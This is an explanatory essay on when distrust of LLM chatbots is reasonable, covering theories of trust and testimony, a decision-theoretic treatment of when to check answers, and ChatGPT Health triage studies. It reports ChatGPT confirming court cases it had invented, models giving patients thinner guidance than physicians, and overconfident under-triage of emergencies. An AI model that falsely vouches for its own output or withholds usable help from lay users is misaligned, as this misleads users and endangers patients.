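# When distrust of large language model chatbots is a reasonable response

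## What trusting and distrusting a chatbot mean

A chatbot is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use chatbots to look things up, get advice and hand off work, and they must decide whether to accept each answer as given. Philosophers and computer scientists have written much about that decision, mostly in terms of trust. Fewer have examined when distrust is reasonable.

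Suppose someone making pancakes asks a chatbot what can replace buttermilk, and it suggests milk with a little lemon juice. The same person then asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. Both answers come from the same program and are equally fluent, but many people would act on the first without a thought and want to check the second with a pharmacist. This makes sense if trust depends on the question as well as the source. A bad substitution ruins a batch of pancakes and is easy to notice, while a bad answer about the drugs can lead to bleeding that nobody connects with the chatbot. The cook has also made enough pancakes to recognise a bad suggestion, but doesn't know enough about pharmacology to do the same.

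### How a chatbot produces an answer

The model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, it processes a huge amount of text, sometimes several petabytes according to Almotahari (2025) in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, and training adjusts the numbers until the network predicts well which piece of text comes next. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network also stores a great deal of information about the world during this process, which people can later draw out with questions. In post-training, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to train the model to answer questions helpfully instead of merely continuing them.

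The company that runs the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user rarely sees. Many chatbots also have a search tool, which fetches web pages and adds their text to the conversation. The model generates its reply from all this material one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it.

The answer about warfarin may therefore come from a pharmacology textbook in the training text, from a page the search tool just fetched, or only from patterns in how sentences about drugs are usually worded. The last can produce a hallucination, which is a false or invented statement presented as fact. Without a citation, the cook cannot tell from the wording which of the three it was.

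### Reliance, trust and distrust

Reliance is acting on an answer or believing it, whatever one thinks of the source. People also rely on chairs and on the weather. Most philosophers think trust requires more than reliance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Annette Baier thinks it also requires dependence on the other person's goodwill, while Katherine Hawley thinks it requires a commitment. In Hawley's example, a colleague always brings too much lunch and leaves the rest for someone else, who comes to rely on it. That person has no grounds for feeling betrayed if one day there are no leftovers, but would have grounds if the two had planned to eat together.

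By either standard, trusting a shelf is a confusion, and trusting a chatbot may be one too. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) report in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that some critics regard talk of trustworthy AI as a category mistake or a marketing ploy. Paul Faulkner describes a less demanding kind of trust, predictive trust, which is relying on another party and believing that it will deliver. If it doesn't, the fitting response is disappointment. This kind of trust is enough for discussing chatbots, and here it means being ready to rely on a source without checking, while exposed to harm if it fails.

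Trusting someone means relying on them without checking, but it doesn't rule out taking precautions in case they fail. Someone who follows a friend's car to make sure the friend drives straight home has stopped trusting the friend, while someone who lends a teenager the car and buys extra insurance may still trust the teenager. Likewise, a cook who asks a chatbot about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, then reads the warfarin leaflet before taking the tablet, is relying on the leaflet. If the cook instead takes the tablet on the chatbot's answer and keeps the doctor's number to hand, the cook is still trusting the chatbot.

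People often confuse withholding trust with distrust. A person who withholds trust doesn't assume an answer is false, but won't rely on it without further support. Distrust is a settled expectation that the source may fail or mislead in some respect, which leads a person to guard against it. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, puts "a neutral space" between trust and distrust. A cook who doesn't know how good chatbots are on drug questions is in that space, while one who has twice caught the chatbot inventing dosages distrusts it. Both call the pharmacist, but if the chatbot did well on a test, that would probably satisfy the first cook, while the second would also want to know what went wrong with the dosages. People can also rely on outputs they distrust. Paaßen and colleagues point to people who do so because workplace rules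 leave them no choice.

Psychologists have tended to give "distrust" a stronger meaning. In a 1998 paper on organisations, Lewicki and colleagues defined it as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct", which they said includes a tendency to attribute sinister intentions. Paaßen and colleagues object that reasons to distrust AI typically arise without any bad intentions. The wariness and watchfulness in the definition still apply reasonably well to chatbots without the assumption of bad intentions.

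Lewicki and colleagues also seem to have been the first to state clearly that trust and distrust are not opposites. Older work put them at two ends of one scale. A second model adds a middle range of suspicion, in which people look for more information. A third treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that one person can have both towards the same party. Paaßen and colleagues favour this third model in principle. They argue that someone who understands an AI system should trust it with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it beyond them. Most philosophers hold that trust is fundamentally trust *to do* something: one might trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to mind the baby. So the cook can trust the chatbot on buttermilk and distrust it on warfarin without contradiction, because these are different tasks.

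Paaßen and colleagues describe experiments in which people in a distrustful frame of mind did better than trusting people in unusual situations, where routine strategies stop working. But distrust also pushes people to disbelieve correct information, which led the psychologist Ruth Mayo to call it a "double-edged sword". Mayo recommends pausing before accepting or rejecting a claim. She concedes that this helps only people who already know something about the subject, and many people ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

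### Trust that a contract will hold

If trust is always trust to do something, a claim about trust has to specify what that something is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls it a contract, which may be explicit or implicit. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. If they see no risk, they are using the model without trusting it. A person distrusts the model with respect to the contract if they believe the model can't keep it and therefore refuse to be vulnerable to what it does.

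The same chatbot can be held to very different contracts. The contract is roughly "suggest something that will work in pancakes" for the buttermilk question and "leave out nothing that could hurt me" for the warfarin question. A chatbot might fulfill the first nearly always and the second much less often. Context is also part of the contract. Jacovi and colleagues note that a medical classifier can do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on samples with unusual features, even though the task looks the same.

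Jacovi and colleagues consider trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it, so that making the model worse would, at least in principle, lower the trust. Suppose a user trusts a diagnostic tool because it has an attractive interface. The tool may in fact be excellent, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But the user's trust is unwarranted, even though nothing has gone wrong yet, because it would stay the same if someone ruined the model behind the interface. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. They also propose measuring people's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

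By the same test, distrust is warranted when the source's inability to keep the contract has caused it. A cook who rejects the chatbot's answer about warfarin out of a general dislike of technology companies may be right to reject it, but the distrust is unwarranted because it would persist however much the chatbot's knowledge of pharmacology improved. Evidence is what normally connects an attitude to a source's real abilities, so in practice trust or distrust is warranted when it fits the evidence about how the source behaves.

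Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways to get evidence that a model can be trusted. One is to inspect how the model reaches its results and check whether the steps match good reasoning on the subject. Lay users can rarely do this because they would need to know already what good reasoning in the field looks like. The other is to assess the results through expert opinion, performance in actual use, or scores on test questions. Test scores support trust only if the test questions resemble the ones the user will ask.

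### Belief by default and belief that a source must earn

Evidence of either kind takes effort to collect, and people believe most of what others tell them without collecting any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sorts views about what entitles them to do so into two main camps. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is a defeater. A defeater is a reason that removes the support for a belief, either by showing that the belief is false (a rebutting defeater) or by showing that the source is unreliable (an undercutting defeater).

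Both camps struggle to explain some cases. A traveller who asks a passer-by for directions seems entitled to believe the reply, despite knowing almost nothing about the person. A three-year-old learns from parents without being able to check whether they usually tell the truth. These cases favour Reid, but others count against him. It would be foolish to believe an anonymous blogger merely because one has no particular reason for doubt. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, apparently in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. Someone who found it would have no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would still be irrational. Some philosophers compromise, for instance by requiring adults, but not small children, to have positive reasons for believing what they are told.

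The default view fits chatbots badly. Reid based it on people's natural disposition to tell the truth and their ability to sense, to some extent, when a speaker should not be trusted. Post-training may give chatbots a substitute for that disposition, but users have few cues for sensing when to distrust a chatbot, since it has no face or tone of voice.

In practice, reductionists and non-reductionists disagree less about chatbots than about strangers. Anyone who knows that chatbots sometimes hallucinate already has an undercutting defeater for what they say. Even on the non-reductionist view, that person needs a reason to set the defeater aside for the question at hand, which is roughly what reductionists required from the start. Ordinary kitchen knowledge gives the cook such a reason for the buttermilk answer but not for the warfarin answer. The two camps still disagree about a user who has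 never heard of hallucination and believes everything a chatbot says. Non-reductionists can consider that user justified, although some of them require hearers to watch for defeaters.

All this assumes that a chatbot's output is testimony. Definitions of testimony usually require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack, as *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, observes. Almotahari argues that language models cannot even make assertions. On this account, people pass on knowledge by assertion as cooperative speakers, disposed to consider the listener's purpose and to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect. Anyone who has it for a partner in a joint undertaking is owed respect in return. Nobody owes a language model that respect, so the model cannot have discursive respect, and its output is not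 assertion. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI assertion*, arguing that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and that others must be able to sanction the asserter. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second.

Almotahari sets out to answer Freiman and Miller, who ask why a gate announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way in both cases. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, adds that people in many domains already treat AI outputs as testimony by judging them true or false, challenging them, accepting corrections from them and citing them, though such habits can be mistaken. The main alternative to treating chatbot outputs as testimony is to class chatbots with instruments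 that people read, such as clocks. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, finds problems with both classifications, and Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that chatbots pose a new challenge that people's strategies for familiar sources don't resolve.

Whether a chatbot is an instrument or a testifier matters less to the cook than the length of the dispute suggests. If it is an instrument, the cook needs to know how accurate it is on drug interactions. If it is a testifier, the known risk of hallucination raises the same question. Marchal and colleagues take a functionalist view, in which an output can justify belief as long as the system reliably tracks the truth, whatever happens inside it. However, Butlin and Viebahn's point about sanctions makes one practical difference. A pharmacist who gives careless advice can lose their licence, and that threat is part of why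 people believe pharmacists. A chatbot faces no such threat, although its maker may have something to lose.

### Deferring to a better source

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how much people should still think for themselves once they have established that a system is reliable, and more reliable than they are. Lange adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority as a party who is in a substantially better position on some subject and whom another person correctly believes to be able and prepared to help. Lange thinks that superior position and reliability matter more than having beliefs or intentions, so some AI systems could qualify. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar objection by arguing that a system can be a source of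 authority without being an expert, and Lange's view requires only that AI systems can be authorities.

The boldest answer is preemption, a view that Linda Zagzebski and others have defended for human authorities. On this view, the authority's verdict replaces your own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The argument for it is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, mixing in your own judgement can only make the result worse.

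For example, suppose a system answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 80 correctly, with unrelated mistakes. On average, they will both be right on 76 questions and disagree on 23, and the system will be right in 19 of those disagreements. A user who always defers to the system will score 95, and one who tosses a coin at every disagreement will average 87.5. A user who could override the system in only the four disagreements where it is wrong would score 99. Preemption is the best policy for a user who cannot tell those four disagreements from the other 19.

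Lange sees the appeal of preemption but rejects it. The objections are familiar from the debate about human authorities, but Lange thinks they apply with more force to AI. Authorities are fallible and may miss something that a layperson knows. Users of an opaque system that is usually right tend to assume that it has already taken their own information into account. Preemption can also keep people relying on a bad source. A human authority may reveal a failure by hesitating or contradicting accepted methods, but AI systems lack such clear signs. Finally, people who replace their own reasons with an unexplained verdict lose the basis for questioning it, as when a doctor adopts a machine's diagnosis without knowing which features it was based on.

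That last objection applies better to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which will give reasons at any length. But those reasons may not reflect what produced the answer. Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that the written reasoning of current models can be a plausible justification for a conclusion the model had already reached.

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the system's output is a strong reason that joins the user's others. The user withholds deference, or reconsiders it, in any of four circumstances:

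1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. In everyday use this comes close to preemption with four exceptions, each of which is a defeater. A pharmacist's disagreement is a rebutting defeater for the chatbot's answer, and a history of invented dosages is an undercutting one. The fourth exception is common with chatbots because users leave out relevant facts. If the cook has a stomach ulcer and never mentioned it, the answer didn't take it into account. Lange recommends that the user either give the chatbot the missing fact and ask again, or weigh that fact themselves.

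The first circumstance is the hardest for chatbots to meet. A program that reads mammograms has a specific domain in which clinicians can validate it, but people use general-purpose language models far beyond anything they were trained for, to the point where, as Paaßen and colleagues put it, the traditional notion of reliability breaks down. Lange expects few current systems to qualify easily as authorities, since that takes sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks and some way for users to notice defeaters. The closest are narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. Even if a chatbot answered questions about drug interactions more accurately than any pharmacist, the cook would lack grounds for treating it as an authority until somebody had measured its accuracy on drug interactions and published the result.

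This gives Lange an account of reasonable mistrust. When the training data are opaque, the track record is poor or biases keep turning up, a user who withholds trust is responding correctly to the evidence, not showing knee-jerk hostility to new technology. The account covers withholding trust from a source that has not proved reliable, but Lange says less about distrust based on who profits from the answer. Lange even counts freedom from economic pressure among the attractions of AI authorities, which is hard to accept for a commercial chatbot.

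### Conditions on the system

Lange's rule relies on the user to monitor the chatbot. The cook has to notice that the question is out of bounds, that errors recur or that a fact is missing, and someone who knows no pharmacology would struggle to notice any of these. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, instead ask what a system must provide, at the moment of use, for reliance on a particular output to be warranted. They name three conditions and assume accuracy as a further one.

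Epistemic humility requires a chatbot to show users the limits of its competence in a form they can act on, and to keep doing so when they push back. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were, and the court later sanctioned the lawyers. Karnatak and colleagues count two failures of humility, one when ChatGPT first gave the invented cases and one when it confirmed them. These failures don't remove the lawyers' own duty to check the citations.

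Epistemic access means that users can inspect what an answer rests on and contest it. A list of citations does not guarantee this. Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial legal research tools that draw on real legal sources and found that the tools hallucinated in response to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries. Some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim, an error that takes a reader far longer to catch than an invented case.

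To resist epistemic injustice, a chatbot must treat all users as people whose knowledge and needs count. A benchmark called IatroBench presented five models with the same clinical facts, once in a patient's question and once in a physician's, and the models gave the physician more complete guidance. In its leading example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral.

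Karnatak and colleagues hold that each condition is necessary and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. The first two fit well with Lange's list, because a system that marks its limits and lets users inspect its sources gives them a chance to spot the defeaters. The third fits less well, because a cook who gets a full and correct answer has grounds to rely on it even if somebody else got a worse one. This condition matters for reliance mainly when the cook gets the worse answer and mistakes a thin answer for a careful one. The framework also applies only to consequential settings, mostly professional ones, so it gives no reason against trusting a chatbot about buttermilk.

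The two accounts can lead to different conclusions in the warfarin case. A chatbot might have an excellent published record on drug interactions but give bare answers, with no sources and no indication of doubt. Lange follows earlier work in tying trust more to the reliability of outputs than to transparency, and could therefore allow the cook to defer to the chatbot as long as there was some way of noticing when the record stopped applying. Karnatak and colleagues would consider the cook's reliance on the answer unwarranted, however good the record and even if the answer was right.

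## High stakes: how reliable an answer must be before one acts on it

Suppose somebody does measure the chatbot's accuracy on drug interactions and finds that it answers 95 questions in 100 correctly. Whether that is accurate enough for the cook to act on an answer depends on what happens if the answer is wrong. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a simple way to work this out.

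### Acting, checking or ignoring

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. Let B be the gain from acting on it if it is right, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c the cost of checking it first, for example by phoning a pharmacist. Assume for now that the check catches every error. The user's options then have these average values:

- Acting unchecked is worth pB − (1 − p)L.
- Checking first is worth pB − c. The user pays for the check every time, gains B when the answer turns out right and drops the answer when it turns out wrong.
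- Ignoring the answer is worth 0.

Acting on an answer without checking it is better than ignoring it when pB > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(B + L). It is better than checking first when (1 − p)L, the average loss from errors, is less than c, the effort of catching them, or when p > 1 − c/L. This second threshold doesn't depend on B because the average gain, pB, is the same with or without the check. So a large possible gain may be a reason to use an answer, but not to skip the check.

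Take p = 0.95, B = 10 and c = 2, in any unit, and compare a small possible loss with a large one:

| | L = 10 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting unchecked | 9.0 | −40.5 |
| Value of checking first | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Value of ignoring the answer | 0 | 0 |
| p at which acting beats ignoring | above 0.5 | above 0.990 |
| p at which acting beats checking | above 0.8 | above 0.998 |

The chatbot is equally reliable in both columns, but acting without checking goes from the best option to by far the worst. With these figures, checking becomes the better choice once L passes 40, because 5 per cent of 40 equals c. If L is smaller than c, checking is never better than acting, however unreliable the chatbot is. The cook with the buttermilk is roughly in this position, because finding a second opinion is more trouble than a failed batch of pancakes.

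High stakes also make it more harmful to misjudge p. For each percentage point by which a user overestimates the chatbot's reliability, the real value of acting is (B + L)/100 lower than the user expects. With B at 10, that shortfall is 0.2 when L is 10 and 10.1 when L is 1,000, which is more than the gain from a right answer. Someone who acts on a serious question without checking the answer therefore needs to know p very precisely, and few users have a long enough record of the chatbot's answers to estimate it that well.

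Checking a chatbot's answer when the stakes are high does not require distrusting the chatbot. A cook who acts on its answer about buttermilk but phones a pharmacist about its answer on warfarin can have the same opinion of the chatbot both times, since only the stakes differ. The cook would have no reason to check if the chatbot were reliable enough or the possible loss were small enough.

### When the check is weak or there is nobody to ask

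Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a fraction d of errors, checking first is worth pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c, and acting unchecked is better than checking when p > 1 − c/(dL). With d = 0.8 and L = 1,000, that threshold falls only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.9975. But the value of checking falls from 7.5 to −2.5, so the user would now do better to ignore the answer. With these numbers, a check has to catch more than 85 per cent of errors before the answer is worth using. A check that also rejects some right answers has to catch an even larger share. The cook who glances at a leaflet, doesn't see ibuprofen mentioned and takes the tablet may be relying on a check that misses too many errors.

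When no other source is available, the user must either act on the answer or ignore it. In the high-stakes example, acting is the better choice only if p exceeds 0.990. This assumes that ignoring the answer does no harm, which is often false when someone is ill. If doing nothing causes an average loss of M, acting is better when p > (L − M)/(B + L). With M = 500, the threshold falls to just under one half. A person who is far from any doctor may therefore reasonably act on an answer that a person who lives near a pharmacy should check. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at New York's Mount Sinai Health System, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the need for health chatbots is real because access to care is limited. A rule against ever acting on a chatbot's medical advice could harm people who lack that access.

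### Whether stakes change what one may believe

The stakes affect what a person should do, but philosophers disagree about whether they also affect what a person knows or may believe. On the traditional view they don't, because knowledge depends only on things like whether the belief is true and how good the evidence is. Defenders of *pragmatic encroachment* think it also depends on what is at stake for the person.

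In "Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification" (2002), Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued that how much evidence a person needs before believing something depends on what is at stake. In their example, a traveller at a Boston station asks whether a train makes all the small stops on its way to Providence, and a stranger says yes, having heard so when buying a ticket. A traveller on holiday who barely minds either way can believe the stranger, but one whose career depends on reaching Foxboro, one of the small stops, ought to check. Jason Stanley draws a similar conclusion in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) from the case of a couple who wonder whether their bank will open on Saturday. One of them was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. Stanley thinks this is enough for them to know that it will open if little depends on it, but not if they have a bill to pay and an almost empty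 account.

The argument behind both cases runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person knows something, it is reasonable for them to act on it.
2. It isn't reasonable for the traveller with a career at stake to board without asking further.
3. So that traveller doesn't know that the train stops at Foxboro.
4. The traveller on holiday has the same evidence and does know it.
5. So stakes can make the difference between knowing and not knowing.

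Critics usually attack the opening premise. Jessica Brown (2008) describes a surgeon who has examined a patient but checks the notes again before removing the left kidney. A student asks whether the surgeon doesn't know which kidney to take out. It seems natural to reply that the surgeon does know, but should check anyway because a mistake would be so terrible. Critics also find it strange that the couple could lose knowledge about the bank's hours because a bill arrived, and get it back by paying the bill. David Rose and colleagues gave a bank story of this kind to people in more than a dozen countries, and reported in "Nothing at Stake in Knowledge" (2019) that raising the stakes made little difference to whether people thought the character knew. Defenders can answer that it would be odd for the surgeon to say "I know it's the left kidney, but I'd better make sure". It does sound odd,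 but that may be because of what people can politely say, not because the surgeon doesn't know.

The cook doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because both sides recommend phoning the pharmacist and the threshold calculation is the same on either view. It matters more when people pass answers on. If Stanley is right, a friend with nothing at stake might know something from a chatbot and tell the cook without the cook coming to know it. The critics would say the cook may well know it but should still check.

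An older argument, from *inductive risk*, reaches a related conclusion about science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient takes more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and let others decide whether to accept the hypothesis. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability is also accepting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2000) found the same problem at earlier stages of research. Pathologists looking for signs that dioxin causes cancer in rats disagreed about borderline slides of liver tissue. Counting these as tumours risks needless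 regulation, while not counting them risks people's health, and pathologists have to choose before anyone has a probability to report.

Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, lists what a person has to weigh for any claim: what they would gain by believing it if it is true, lose by believing it if it is false, lose by not believing it if it is true, and gain by not believing it if it is false. These correspond closely to the gains and losses in the calculation above. Wanting the claim to be true doesn't belong on the list. A cook with a headache would like ibuprofen to be safe, but that is no reason to accept weaker evidence that it is. Magnus also observes that nobody could weigh all this explicitly every time, since estimating the losses means forming further beliefs that have possible losses of their own. The trade-off is a standard for judging whether a belief was responsible,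 and people often meet it without calculating.

People who rely on software may inherit a trade-off that somebody else made. Magnus imagines an engineer who cuts corners to meet a deadline, exposing users to risks that reflect neither their own values nor, really, the company's. Similarly, when a chatbot tells a patient that a pain can wait until Monday, it applies a threshold for seeking care that was fixed in training, without regard to what this patient stands to lose. Jeffrey's division of labour would help here, because the chatbot would give a probability and the patient would weigh the stakes. But this works only if the chatbot's stated confidence is higher when its answer is more likely to be right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6 per cent of the confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency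 the chatbots underestimated.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

The chance of an error, held constant so far, can in practice rise with the stakes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and two days later researchers at Mount Sinai began testing how well it judged the urgency of medical cases (triage). For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the patient reported a misleading remark from a friend or relative. Each of the 960 responses had to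 name one of four levels of care.

Three physicians had set the right level beforehand. For half the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels. For the other half only one level was right, and the chatbot did much worse at both ends of the scale than in the middle:

| Right level of care | Cases | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
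| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

In 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52 per cent), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of the 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home (65 per cent), it recommended more care than they needed, usually a doctor's appointment and never a visit to the emergency department.

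The 52 per cent figure comes from only four emergencies, based on two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In its explanation of the asthma case, the chatbot identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of trouble, but discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, all 128 responses were correct. They suggest that the chatbot identifies classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how a condition is likely to develop.

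The chatbot was also swayed when a patient reported a companion's remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. In cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, such remarks raised the share of responses that departed from the usual recommendation from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but these were 21 out of 40, and some of the remarks had been false alarms. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. In cases with a single right level, the remarks had no significant effect. This is good evidence that an irrelevant comment can change a close decision, but weaker evidence that a companion's dismissive remark will lead the chatbot to send home a patient who is in danger.

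The chatbot's safeguard for suicidal patients, a banner with a crisis line, was harder to predict, and a user who had seen it once could not count on seeing it again. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message also contained normal laboratory results. Only four of the 14 versions of suicidal patients' messages ever triggered it.

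### OpenAI's reply and the later tests

OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health this way, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while it was improving the model.

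The journal's reviewers had made similar points in the *Peer Review File*. One doubted that cases written by clinicians resemble what consumers type, and thought that people in a real emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. Another noted that there were few emergencies and questioned the count of 960, since varying details such as race and sex had mostly left the answers unchanged. The researchers replied that they needed standardised cases to isolate the effect of each variation, and argued that real patients, who leave things out, would probably get worse advice.

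Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the form of the questions mattered. The original prompt required a single letter from A to D, based only on the information in the message, and did not allow the chatbot to ask questions. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. With the original prompt, the models underrated the urgency of the four emergency cases in 17 per cent of responses. This rose to 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, and to 21 per cent when they used the patient's words but required a single letter.

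The prose answers were less alarming than the 50 per cent figure makes them seem. For ketoacidosis, a typical answer advised the patient to test their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. The AI judges that scored the answers counted only the main recommendation, so they recorded this one as "within 24–48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample considered two such answers appropriate and safe, and doubted that the asthma case was a clear emergency.

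Requiring models to answer with a letter can also make them look worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on an asthma case they had prepared themselves. Three of the models each chose the emergency department in at most 6 of 25 attempts when they had to give a letter, and in all 25 when they could write freely. The researchers concluded in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores triage accuracy, but they withdrew that claim in the current version.

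This is a good reason not to quote 52 per cent as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but it is weaker support for OpenAI's position. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the model gave a new response under each format, so they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. Under every format, most responses to the asthma case without test results also fell short of the emergency level. If the original physicians judged that case correctly, this is a weakness that several models share.

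OpenAI's point about follow-up questions holds only if the chatbot asks them. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) gave 11 models patients' accounts in stages, so that the right response was sometimes to ask for a missing fact. Even when told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the models asked in only 33.5 per cent of the responses where they should have. They often recommended care too early, which is a safer mistake than false reassurance. Each reply received a single label, so one that gave advice and then asked a question could have counted as advice.

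Conversation with real people introduces further errors. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which a model gave accurate advice on its own but did far worse when people supplied the information. Some users left out important details or misread the reply, and sometimes the model gave too much weight to a single term.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (July 2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Physicians judged the prose answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 8 per cent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent. Across all 150 questions, the figures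 were 4.7, 9.3 and 13.3 per cent. The overall rates are lower partly because a chatbot can't underrate the urgency of a problem when the right advice is to stay at home. ChatGPT-5.5's 8 per cent also represents only four errors.

In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared answers to representative health conversations and found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals than either older models or other physicians. This comparison is closer to ordinary use than making a model answer with a single letter, though the company ran it on its own product. But when OpenAI opened the health features to users across the United States in July, it warned in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and advised people to verify important information.

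Chatbots don't always make more errors when the stakes are higher. The six models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* recognised most emergencies, and their more common error was to confuse routine appointments with staying at home. But half the test cases were emergencies, which favours a model that tends to send people to hospital. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models caught every urgent case and erred only on milder ones. ChatGPT Health also got textbook emergencies right. These results suggest that chatbots do well when the description makes the danger plain and worse when it doesn't. Patients often can't tell which situation they are in, and may be asking the chatbot for that reason.

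### Why "you can wait" needs more support than "go to hospital"

Wrongly telling a patient to go to hospital wastes an evening, may bring a large bill and adds to crowding in the emergency department, while wrongly telling them to wait can be fatal. If these losses are scored as 10 and 1,000, and the burden of checking either answer as 2, the patient can act on "go to hospital" without checking when it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right, but "you can wait" must be more than 99.8 per cent likely to be right. A chatbot can easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

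In the January test, by contrast, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7 per cent of the time when the physicians considered both a visit within 24–48 hours and the emergency department acceptable. A cautious patient might have wanted a lower threshold for emergency care. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, but as Xiao and colleagues point out, it would have little clinical value.

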